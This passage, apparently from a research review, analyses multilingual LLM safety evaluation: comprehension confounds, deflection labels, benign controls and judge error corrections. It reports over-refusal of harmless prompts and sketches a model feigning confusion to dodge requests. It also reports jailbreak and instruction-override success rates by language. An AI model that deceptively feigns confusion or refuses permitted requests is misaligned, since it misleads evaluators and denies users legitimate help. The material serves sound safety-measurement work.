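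| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A question that is hard in one language tends to be hard in others, but a question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Japanese. Difficulty rankings agree better between German and Russian than between French and Telugu. German and Russian also agree best on discrimination, which is how well each question separates strong models from weak ones, but their correlation is only 0.275.

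The Indo-European languages raise the average agreement somewhat, but most of it remains without them. When Dhar and colleagues removed these languages from MGSM, W rose from 0.544 to 0.560, and they concluded that the agreement did not depend on them. But the chance value of W also rose, from 0.09 to 0.20, because only five languages were left. Removing the Indo-European languages lowered the average correlation from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU.

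Noise probably lowers the agreement on discrimination between languages a little, but it can't explain most of the disagreement. A hundred test-takers is very few for this kind of statistical model. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions and found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable results for individual questions when there are few models. In Dhar and colleagues' data, two estimation methods agreed closely on difficulty (0.93) but hardly at all on discrimination (0.13). Dhar and colleagues kept the method that gave sensible positive values, and checked it by splitting the models into random halves and fitting each half separately. Within one language, the halves' discrimination rankings had an average correlation of 0.61, far above the 0.10 between languages.

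In Global MMLU, question difficulty correlates more strongly between languages for science and medical questions (0.59 on average) than for the rest (0.49). Dhar and colleagues suggest that this is because science questions rest on definite facts and reasoning steps, whereas the others depend more on culture and phrasing.

### Finding the questions that shifted

A correlation of 0.50 leaves room for many individual questions to change. To find them, Dhar and colleagues tested for DIF in difficulty, comparing each language with English:

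1. They ranked the questions by difficulty in every language and calculated how much each question's rank varied.
2. They took the quarter with the steadiest ranks as anchors. In MGSM that was 63 questions, which left 187 to test.
3. They used the anchors to estimate how much harder the whole test was in the other language, and subtracted that from each remaining question's change in difficulty.
4. They flagged a question if the remaining shift was statistically significant, with a correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged questions.

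Suppose the anchors are 0.5 logits harder in Swahili than in English, and another question has a difficulty of 0.2 logits in English and 1.9 in Swahili. Its raw shift is 1.7 logits, and subtracting the anchors' 0.5 gives a corrected shift of 1.2. A 1.2-logit shift lowers a 50% chance of success to 23%.

On MGSM the test flagged 48.3% of the questions on average. Swahili and Telugu had the highest rate, 63.1% each, and the other eight languages ranged from 34.2% to 59.9%. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%, but Swahili was far above the others:

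| Language (Global MMLU) | Questions flagged | Average shift in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Across both benchmarks, the shifts change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for flagged questions.

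Science and technology questions had the most DIF (45.1%) and humanities the least (23.5%), which is odd given that science kept its difficulty order better. This may be because the test detects shifts more easily in some subjects. If nearly every model gets a question right, results from a hundred models reveal little about its difficulty, and even a large shift may not reach significance. This might also explain why Global MMLU had fewer flagged questions than MGSM but larger average shifts (1.50 logits against 1.14).

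Some of the flagged questions may have little to do with the models' comprehension. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that a German version of an MGSM question omitted the word "not", so it asked how many girls *were* in the scouts. They also found that a widely used program for extracting answers misread French number formats and did not recognise Bengali numerals. When they corrected the questions and the program, GPT-5's score in French rose from 80.0% to 98.4%, and the Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 45.2% to 91.2%. Dhar and colleagues used different scoring software, but they cite the original MGSM, so its mistranslations are probably among their flagged questions.

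Other benchmarks have similar errors. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found that translation errors in machine-translated tests in European languages were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points. In one French question, "wrong" was translated as "faux" (false), which turned a moral judgement into a factual one.

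### The choice of anchors

All the DIF rates depend on the anchors, and Dhar and colleagues assume, without showing it, that questions with steady ranks are invariant. As with translated exams, a shift common to all questions leaves every rank unchanged. A question can also shift on its own and keep its rank. If the easiest question has a difficulty of −4 and the next easiest −2.5, the easiest can become a full logit harder and still rank first. Choosing anchors by rank therefore probably favours very easy and very hard questions, whose difficulty is hardest to estimate.

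Some methods work without anchors, but they need assumptions too. *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of DIF methods by Wallin and Huang (2026), describes one that picks the overall shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. When all questions discriminate equally, that shift is the median effect. In their example, five questions have true effects of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The median is 0, so the method gets the right answer. If the third question also had an effect of 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the two questions without DIF would appear to have effects of −0.6 logits.

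The method can fail when about half the questions or more have shifted in the same direction. Swahili is close to that point, because the 118 flagged questions are 47% of the test even if every MGSM anchor is sound. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF without known anchors as an open problem.

Dhar and colleagues also used the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other questions. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that anchors chosen this way may themselves have DIF, and that the false-alarm rate may be higher than intended.

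The scales also need a common unit, which is hard to set when discrimination varies between languages. Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty because, as they acknowledge, they could not find anchors with stable discrimination. Some of the apparent shift in difficulty could be a change in discrimination.

I don't expect better anchors to eliminate the DIF, because the difficulty rankings disagree too much. Changing the anchors would mostly change which questions are flagged. But the exact percentages are uncertain, and so is Dhar and colleagues' conclusion that the instability lies in particular items and not in a language, because they subtract the language's overall effect before analysing the items.

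### Benchmark scores as a measure of comprehension

Researchers already use Global MMLU alongside safety work. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether training models to refuse damages their general abilities. That use is reasonable, but it is much harder to justify treating a model's Swahili score as the share of harmful Swahili requests that it understands.

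The best evidence in favour of benchmark scores is that they rank models fairly consistently. Dhar and colleagues used the one-parameter model to select half of the questions in one language, then scored models on those questions in another. For models left out of the fitting, the median correlation between the resulting ranking and the full test was 0.949 on MGSM and 0.877 on Global MMLU. A fair number of flawed questions does little harm when the aim is to rank models within a language.

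A model's overall score in L can be a poor predictor of whether it can handle a single request. Suppose the score implies a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. The chance falls to 34% if that question is 1.5 logits harder in L than the score implies, and rises to 91% if it is 1.5 logits easier. Harmful prompts may vary in this way as much as exam questions do, or more, but these data can't show whether they do because none of the questions is a safety item.

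Unequal discriminations make the problem worse. Converting one language's scale to another's multiplies all its discriminations by the same number. This doesn't change their ranking, so no conversion can reconcile rankings that correlate at only 0.10. Dhar and colleagues don't formally test metric invariance, but their results are strong evidence against it. Even within the benchmark, then, a one-unit drop in ability may not mean the same thing in Swahili as in English.

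This weakens the case for estimating willingness by subtracting the competence gap on a benchmark from the refusal gap. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for cultural knowledge. It takes the gap between English and a local language on questions about local culture, subtracts the gap on questions that need no local knowledge, and interprets the remainder as better access to knowledge through the local language. The remainder is positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. But the paper's one-parameter model assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language and that all questions discriminate equally. Dhar and colleagues' results make both assumptions look doubtful. The direction of the finding may well survive, because errors on individual questions partly cancel. The subtraction would be much shakier for refusals, because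 it would take a gap in exam ability away from a gap in a different trait, with no reason to think the units match.

A right or wrong answer doesn't prove whether a model understood the question. A model can understand a Swahili history question perfectly and not know the answer. It can also answer a mistranslated question correctly. In one MGSM translation, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but Peter and colleagues found that most models worked out the intended meaning and solved the problem.

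Reading tests are closer to what a safety tester needs. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) asked models the same questions about matched articles in 18 languages and found scores about 17% lower outside English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models in 12 languages and found that, surprisingly, they scored higher in several Romance languages than in English. However, both results are averages over ordinary text.

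This error also distorts the estimate of willingness. In the earlier example, the model refused 44% of harmful requests in L but understood only half of the requests, so it refused 88% of those it understood. A tester who used a benchmark score of 70% as the comprehension rate would calculate 63% instead. The tester would need a comprehension probe on the harmful requests themselves to discover the difference.

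All of Dhar and colleagues' models are small by current standards, and item difficulties may behave differently in larger ones. On the corrected MGSM, Peter and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores in its best and worst languages were only 1.6 percentage points apart, while weaker models still had larger gaps. If a model scores almost perfectly in every language, those scores can't explain why it refuses less in one of them. The model may understand harmful requests equally well in every language, or grade-school maths may just be too easy to reveal differences in understanding.

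## African-language safety benchmarks: counting answers that miss the request

A model's exam score in a language is a poor guide to whether it understood a particular harmful request. The simplest remedy is to read the answer and give deflections a third label, alongside refusals and harmful answers.

The idea goes back to 2023, when Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of 315 unsafe English prompts with versions in nine other languages, according to *BabelSafe* (2026). One of their labels was "invalid", which *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares to its own category for irrelevant or incoherent answers. In 2024, Shen and colleagues separately reported how often answers in each language were harmful and how often they followed the instruction at all.

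As before, *c* is the share of requests that the model understands, *w* the refusal rate for those, *g* the blind refusal rate, and *q* the chance that an attempt to help is usable. The deflection rate is then

D = (1 − c)·(1 − g) + c·(1 − w)·(1 − q)

The first term covers requests that the model misread and did not refuse. The second covers requests that it understood and tried to help with, but failed. Since refusals, harmful answers and deflections add up to 100%, the deflection rate *D* adds no information to a report that already gives both the refusal rate *R* and the harm rate *H*. Its main use is to stop people from relying on *R* or *H* alone.

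It also suggests a simple correction, leaving out the deflections and calculating R / (R + H). For the invented Model A, which misunderstood half of the requests, this adjusted refusal rate is 89%, close to the true value of *w*, 88%. For Model B, which understood everything but could barely write the language, the adjusted rate is also 89%, but the true value is 44%. The correction works if deflections come from misreading but fails if they come from bad writing, because refusing takes much less skill than helping.

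### Three labels in seven languages

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the three labels to answers in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. They translated JailbreakBench, an English benchmark with 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, and also adapted the harmful prompts to African settings. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote another 343 harmful prompts, discarding any that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Most languages have a second version of these 343 prompts that mixes in English. Native speakers corrected the translations, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

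On average over 16 models, the refusal rate was 78% in English and 63% in the African languages. Nearly all of the difference went into deflections, which rose from 6% to 20%. Harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. But the average conceals large differences between models:

| Model (English → African languages) | Refused | Harmful | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% → 17.8% | 39.9% → 38.1% | 3.8% → 44.1% |
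| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% → 83.1% | 5.8% → 9.3% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% → 43.4% | 13.9% → 32.6% | 5.0% → 24.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.8% → 75.5% | 26.1% → 15.6% | 9.1% → 8.9% |

Refusal rates for GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both about 38 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. GPT-3.5's harm rate hardly changed, but Claude Haiku 4.5's more than doubled. Gemma 3 27B refused more often in the African languages than in English.

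Akinode and colleagues found that prompts with African settings drew more harmful answers than plain translations did. Much of that increase also appears in English, where GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of the original prompts and 23% of the adapted ones. Adapting a prompt changes its content, so a fair comparison between languages has to use the same set in both.

### Igbo and Chichewa

GPT-4.1's labels matched those of native speakers only 65% of the time, so the human labels are better evidence about individual languages. Three native speakers per language labelled the answers of five models to the same 50 harmful prompts. The last two columns follow from the first three:

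| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected | Harmful or deflected | Adjusted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 38.4% | 68% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 57.2% | 47% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 47% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 73.2% | 55% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 73.2% | 44% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 84.8% | 41% |

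Swahili has the most resources of the six languages, yet its harm rate is higher than Igbo's, so models look safer in Igbo if only harm is counted. Deflection rates alone don't track resources either. Igbo's is more than twice Chichewa's, although both languages are in the benchmark's lowest resource group. When Akinode and colleagues added harmful answers and deflections together, the languages followed the expected order, with Swahili doing best, then Hausa, then the three with the fewest resources. The exception is Amharic, which has about as many resources as Hausa. The researchers suspect that its script is the cause, because models split it into text units inefficiently.

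But the combined rate of harmful answers and deflections is 100% minus the refusal rate, so it shows the same resource pattern as the refusal rate. Adding the two labels together also loses the distinction that the third label was meant to provide. The separate rates are more informative. In Chichewa, 42% of the answers were harmful, so the models often understood the request and helped, while in Igbo more than half of the answers missed the request.

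Leaving out deflections reverses the order of Igbo and Chichewa, with refusal rates of 55% and 47%. That difference could easily be chance, since it is based on 122 Igbo and 195 Chichewa answers. Leaving out deflections also shrinks the gap between Swahili and Igbo from 35 points to 13. Each language had its own annotators, and if the Igbo annotators were stricter about what counts as an answer, they would label more responses as deflections even when the text was equally good. The Amharic figures are the least certain, because the three annotators chose three different labels for 36 of the 250 answers.

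If a deflection comes from misreading, a clearer prompt should turn it into either a refusal or a harmful answer, and the outcome would be some evidence of the model's willingness to comply. The prompts that mix in English come close to this test. With them, Claude Haiku 4.5's deflections fell by 15 points on average and its harmful answers by 8, so its refusals rose by 23. The average harm rate also fell for the other five models, though for three of them by only about a point. These results make the models look more like Model A than Model B. But English words might trigger English safety training directly, so the models would not necessarily refuse as often if they learned better Igbo.

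When a model understands more requests, it can also give more harmful answers. On the Nigerian-written prompts in Amharic, deflections fell from 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with its successor, Grok-4.3. Refusals rose from 37% to 54%, but harmful answers rose too, from 13% to 18%.

### Scoring comprehension separately in Yoruba

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, had people score comprehension as a separate question. They gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language then scored a sample of 2,160 answers, with a yes or no each for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. An answer counted as understood if it dealt with the content of the prompt, even if it was in the wrong language. Four of the models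 illustrate the range of results:

| Model | Language | Understood | Refused | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | English | 99% | 34% | 13% |
| | Yoruba | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 98% | 69% | 13% |
| | Yoruba | 92% | 55% | 6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | English | 50% | 47% | 18% |
| | Yoruba | 72% | 1% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 82% | 21% | 34% |
| | Yoruba | 8% | 0% | 11% |

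Qwen3 32B has the lowest harm rate of the models in Yoruba, but it understood only about 10 of its 120 sampled prompts, far too few to estimate its willingness to comply with harmful requests. In Pidgin, where it understood 87% of prompts, its harm rate was 28%, about twice the English figure.

Gemini 2.0 Flash still understood nearly everything in Yoruba. Assuming it understood every request it refused, its refusal rate for understood requests was 60%, a real but modest decline from 70% in English. Its harm rate halved. GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case of a change in willingness. It understood most of the Yoruba prompts, refused almost none of them, and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English.

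GPT-4o Mini's English comprehension score of 50% is not credible, though. The share of requests it was scored as understanding and the share it refused add up to almost 100%, so the annotators probably scored most of its refusals as not understood. A short stock apology doesn't show that the model understood the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusals must mostly have counted as understood, perhaps because they gave reasons. So even a separate comprehension score can depend on how a model phrases its refusals, if annotators judge comprehension from the same answer.

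In Yoruba, 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were harmful, but only 8% showed understanding of the request, so at least some harmful answers were to requests it had not understood. The formula for the harm rate assumes this never happens. One possible reason for these harmful answers is that the model sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and repeating a hateful prompt may count as hate speech.

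### Low harm without refusal

Poor comprehension can make a model look safe in well-resourced languages too. Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models and 27 models built for particular countries on harmful prompts specific to ten countries. If an answer gives no harmful help, their judge checks whether it is relevant. A refusal that recognises the harmful intent counts as "ideal safe", and an irrelevant or incoherent reply counts as "neutral safe".

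The leading models almost never gave neutral-safe answers. Seven national models had a harm rate below 35%, and four of those gave more neutral-safe answers than refusals. Across the national models, the harm rate and the neutral-safe rate had a correlation of −0.81. Choi and colleagues call this pattern "comprehension-masked safety", but they acknowledge that part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a model with a harm rate of 90% cannot have a neutral-safe rate above 10%. Better evidence is that two of the models with the lowest harm rates, CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B, scored close to chance on a separate test, Global MMLU.

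Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, found even larger gaps in four small open models. He gave each one 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali, with an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". A version of Claude Sonnet labelled the answers as refused, complied or unclear, and Dahir, a native speaker, labelled the few that it declined to judge. He then gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts and recorded how often they stayed on topic:

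| Model | Refused in English | Refused / complied / unclear in Somali | Adjusted refusal rate in Somali | On topic for harmless Somali prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60 / 10 / 30 | 86% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25 / 4 / 71 | 86% | 0% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5 / 4 / 91 | 56% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7 / 12 / 81 | 37% | 6% |

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B have the same adjusted refusal rate, not far below their English rates. This rate may be roughly right for Gemma 2 9B. But Qwen 2.5 7B did not stay on topic for any harmless prompt, so it probably did not understand the 25 harmful requests it refused. It may have reacted to a familiar word or refused regardless of the content. It also refused 12% of the harmless prompts.

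Dahir also checked the 30 Somali answers labelled "complied". Only nine, all from Gemma 2 9B, were coherent passages mainly in Somali. Most of the others were too short, too garbled or too mixed with code to be much use, so even the small number of "complied" answers overstates the practical harm.

### Benign controls

Dahir's harmless prompts were an afterthought and do not match the harmful ones. A matched harmless control goes through the same change of language as the harmful request. If the change makes requests harder to understand, models should deflect more of the harmless requests and also give fewer harmful answers, because they can't help with a request they did not understand. If harmful answers increase instead, a loss of comprehension can't be the whole explanation.

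Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, did this with nine models that accept spoken input. They turned JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless prompts into speech in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and into speech that mixes two of these languages. The largest changes came when neither language was English:

| Answers | One language | Two languages, neither English |
|---|---|---|
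| Harmless requests: answered | 70.9% | 55.7% |
| Harmless requests: deflected | 4.6% | 16.7% |
| Harmless requests: refused | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Harmful requests: harmful answer | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests: deflected | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| Harmful requests: refused | 81.5% | 69.8% |

The models understood speech that mixed two languages less well than speech in one. Of the harmless requests they did not refuse, they properly answered 94% in one language and 77% in mixed speech. If their willingness had stayed the same, the harm rate should have fallen in proportion, from 16.4% to about 13.4%, but it rose to 20.9%. The models complied with roughly 17% of the harmful requests they understood in one language and 27% in mixed speech, as estimated by dividing each harm rate by the matching share of proper answers.

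For Voxtral, a speech model from the French company Mistral, the same calculation gives a rise from 48% to 63%. Its harm rate rose only from 46.8% to 49.8% because its drop in comprehension nearly offset its rise in willingness. These estimates assume that the harmless requests the models refused were no harder to understand than the rest, and that harmful requests lost as much clarity as harmless ones.

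Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that the cause is a failure of safety training, not of understanding. Their controls rule out the simpler explanation that the models missed the request entirely, but they don't quite rule out partial misunderstanding. A model might recognize the topic of a request but miss the part that makes it harmful, and so answer as if the request were innocent. The judge counted any on-topic answer of some value to the harmful goal as harmful, so partial misunderstanding could raise the harm rate. All five languages are also well resourced, so the result may not carry over to Igbo or Somali.

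TukaBench's harmless prompts cast some doubt on the contrast between Igbo and Chichewa. GPT-4.1 labelled eight models' responses to these prompts, and the average deflection rate was 13% in English, 18% in Swahili, 24% in Igbo, 32% in Chichewa and 38% in Yoruba. These rates suggest that the models handle Igbo slightly better than Chichewa, whereas the human labels for harmful prompts suggested that they handle it much worse. The two sets of labels come from different judges and partly different models, so it isn't clear which is closer to the truth.

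### Evasion, blind refusal and feigned confusion

A deflection label is used to infer from an answer whether the model understood the request, but an answer can miss the request for other reasons. TukaBench's label also covers incomplete and evasive answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the harmful prompts in English, a language it certainly understands. The same model's rate was close to zero in XL-SafetyBench, as were those of the other leading models, but the corresponding label there requires an irrelevant or incoherent reply. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from these definitions, although the prompts differed too. Benchmarks also classify empty answers differently, with SpeechJBB counting them as refusals and SomaliBench Eval as unclear. Deflection rates from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable. Within one benchmark, the increase from English to another language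 is more informative than the rate itself.

Blind refusals are a harder problem because they look the same as informed ones. SALMoNN, one of the speech models that Ceccatelli and colleagues tested, refused 72% of harmful requests that used a single language. But it refused 62% of the harmless ones too, and in a separate test it could transcribe almost none of the speech. When the speech mixed two languages other than English, its refusals of harmful requests rose to 84% and its harm rate fell from 25% to 11%. Judged by the three labels alone, SALMoNN would seem to become safer as its input becomes harder to understand.

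A high refusal rate on harmless prompts is a warning sign in text models too. On *IndicSafe*, a benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026). Some of those refusals may just be overcaution.

TukaBench may have the same problem, though it is less obvious there. In Yoruba, the eight models deflected 38% of the harmless prompts but only 15% of the matched harmful ones. Presumably, they refused some harmful requests that they could not have answered properly even if the requests had been harmless. They may have understood those requests and lacked only the Yoruba to answer, or they may have been reacting to a word or two.

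A model could also feign confusion by deliberately giving an irrelevant reply to a harmful request it understood. This would be labelled inability, although it is a way of declining and so belongs under propensity. None of these benchmarks tests for it. A benign control would help if the model feigned confusion only on harmful requests, because it would then deflect harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. In the Yoruba figures, deflections were more common on the harmless prompts, but this is weak evidence against feigning because most answers to the harmful prompts were open refusals. If a model pretended to know no Yoruba at all, it would deflect both kinds of request equally, and comparing its answers would not reveal the pretence.

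## Government joint tests and the errors of automated judges

Most multilingual safety tests use a language model as a judge to label the answers. On African languages, GPT-4.1 agreed with native speakers only 65% of the time. If a judge makes different mistakes in different languages, its labels can show a gap between two languages even when the tested model behaves identically in both. Some of the most detailed evidence on these errors comes from a joint exercise by government institutes, in which people checked an automated judge's labels in ten languages.

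### Ten languages and two models

Singapore led the exercise for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, together with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), appears under the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testers gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts: 148 on privacy, 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and 251 designed to override a model's instructions. The testers used only part of the set in some languages.

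A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People fluent in the language then checked both labels. Where they disagreed with the judge, the published rates use the human labels.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. In French the average gap was about one point. The prompts that try to override instructions produced larger gaps. In Japanese they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time, compared with 23% in English.

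On 400 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, people counted refusals in 38% of one model's Japanese answers and 56% of the other's. In Mandarin, the first model refused 44% of the prompts and the second refused 23%. Both models refused about 60% of the French prompts. A low refusal rate did not necessarily mean harmful answers, because some of the prompts were harmless. In French, more than 80% of the non-refusals were acceptable.

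An acceptable answer didn't always show understanding either. Many Telugu answers passed as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. One Telugu prompt asked about the ethnicity of a named school pupil. The model turned the pupil's name into "Bank High School" and then declined on privacy grounds, which is close to a blind refusal. A question about creating malware drew an ethical warning in English but only general information about software development in Farsi. The model may have misread the Farsi question or politely avoided it. The testers added a "not applicable" label for edge cases during the exercise but did not score comprehension separately.

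### Refusals that the judge missed

People and the judge disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), followed by Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English, the figure was 5% or less. These rates don't give the direction of the errors, but the Japanese team also published counts for the AILuminate prompts:

| Japanese answers (400 per model) | One model | The other model |
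|---|---|---|
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals, according to the judge | 67 | 150 |
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers, according to the judge | 41 | 11 |

People agreed with every refusal that the automated judge found, but it found only 44% of one model's refusals and 67% of the other's. Using the judge alone would have given Japanese refusal rates of 17% and 38% instead of 38% and 56%. The judge also missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the other's. It put all the missed answers in the middle category, for acceptable answers that were not refusals, which made both refusal and harm look rarer than they were.

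Differences in how models phrase refusals probably explain part of this. English refusals tended to open with "I cannot", whereas Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start. The annotators suggest that the models may have picked up a cultural norm against blunt refusals, which can seem impolite in Farsi. In Swahili, the judge mostly made the opposite error, counting significantly more refusals than people did, although it also missed one that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't".

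An automated judge can hide a gap between languages as well as create one. According to the network's first summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until human reviewers found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

The human labels have weaknesses too. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdict and which model had written the answer. That may have made them more likely to agree with the judge, and might partly explain why they never overruled it when it labelled an answer a refusal. Most languages had few annotators. Korean had four reviewers, who disagreed significantly in several cases and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

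### How a judge creates a gap by itself

Two numbers describe a judge's errors on refusals. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. If *p* is the true refusal rate, the judge will on average report

observed = sensitivity·p + (1 − specificity)·(1 − p)

Suppose a model refuses 800 of 1,000 harmful prompts in English and 800 of the same 1,000 in language L. In English, the judge has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 97%, so it finds 784 of the refusals, wrongly counts 6 of the other 200 answers as refusals, and reports a refusal rate of 79%. In L, its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity 95%, so it finds 680 refusals, wrongly counts 10 other answers, and reports 69%. The judge's errors create the whole ten-point gap, so it would be wrong to attribute it to weaker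 safety training in L or poor comprehension of L.

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English this is 0.76 / 0.95 = 80%, and for L it is 0.64 / 0.80 = 80%. The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge's labels then contain no information about *p*. Even when it works, it recovers only the true refusal rate, which still depends on comprehension and blind refusal as well as willingness.

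### How many human labels the correction needs

Testers can only learn the judge's sensitivity and specificity in L by having people label some answers in L. Checking only the answers that the judge called refusals isn't enough, because any refusals it missed are among the other answers.

Suppose the judge labels 1,000 answers in L, and people label a separate random sample from the same model. With the error rates above, the approximate 95% margins of error for the corrected refusal rate are:

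| Answers labelled by people | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±4 points |

The uncorrected figure of 69% is 11 points too low, although its margin of only ±3 points makes it look more precise. In English, 200 human labels would bring the corrected rate to within about 3 points, because the judge is better there. The languages with the weakest judges therefore need the most human labels, but they often have the fewest available annotators.

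Testers need to measure the judge's errors on a separate sample for each combination of model and language. Measuring them once per language and reusing them for every model would save work, but it can badly distort the results. In the Japanese counts, correcting the first model's rate with the sensitivity measured on the second gives 25% instead of 38%, and correcting the second model's rate with the sensitivity measured on the first gives 85% instead of 56%. At 200 labels per sample, two models in ten languages would take 4,000 labels.

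The correction may not be the best use of that many fresh labels. If people label a random 200 of the 1,000 answers in L, the refusal rate from those labels alone has a margin of about ±5.5 points, narrower than the ±7 in the table. A better method combines the human labels with the judge's by measuring the share of true refusals under each of the judge's labels. In the example, 98.6% of the answers that the judge called refusals are true refusals, and so are 38.7% of the rest. The judge called 69% of all the answers refusals, so the estimate is 0.69 × 0.986 + 0.31 × 0.387 = 80%, with a margin of about ±4.4 points.

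A judge's error rates are harder to interpret when models don't answer in the language of the prompt. In the joint exercise, 62% of the answers to the Japanese AILuminate prompts were in English, as were over 75% of one model's answers to the Telugu prompts. For that model, a judge's sensitivity "in Telugu" is therefore mostly its sensitivity on English text. If the next version of the model answers in Telugu, the old error rates may no longer apply.

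### How consistent judges are across languages

Other studies suggest that the problems with the joint exercise's judge extend to other models. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on parallel material from five datasets, so that only the language changed. Their verdicts were inconsistent across languages, and they did poorly in low-resource ones. Larger judges and those with multilingual training were no more consistent, so switching to a bigger model may not fix the problem. However, the study covers general tasks such as question answering, and newer judges may do better.

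For safety labels, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 answers from their South Asian benchmark. Their judge, GPT-4o, reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.63 across languages. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised the overall figure only from 0.64 to 0.67. Even a good kappa can't be used in the correction, which needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

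A judge's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as the model behind it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods that share one judge model and found that they differed substantially in how well their judgments matched people's. A tester who rewrites the instructions, or translates them into L, should therefore measure the judge's errors again.

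Few researchers have studied any of this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 computational linguistics papers that mention language models as judges. Only 33 of them use such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, and four of those deal with safety or toxicity. Most of the 33 rely on a single judge.

### When two rates are comparable

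*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. It discusses comparisons between AI systems and between attack methods, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons between languages.

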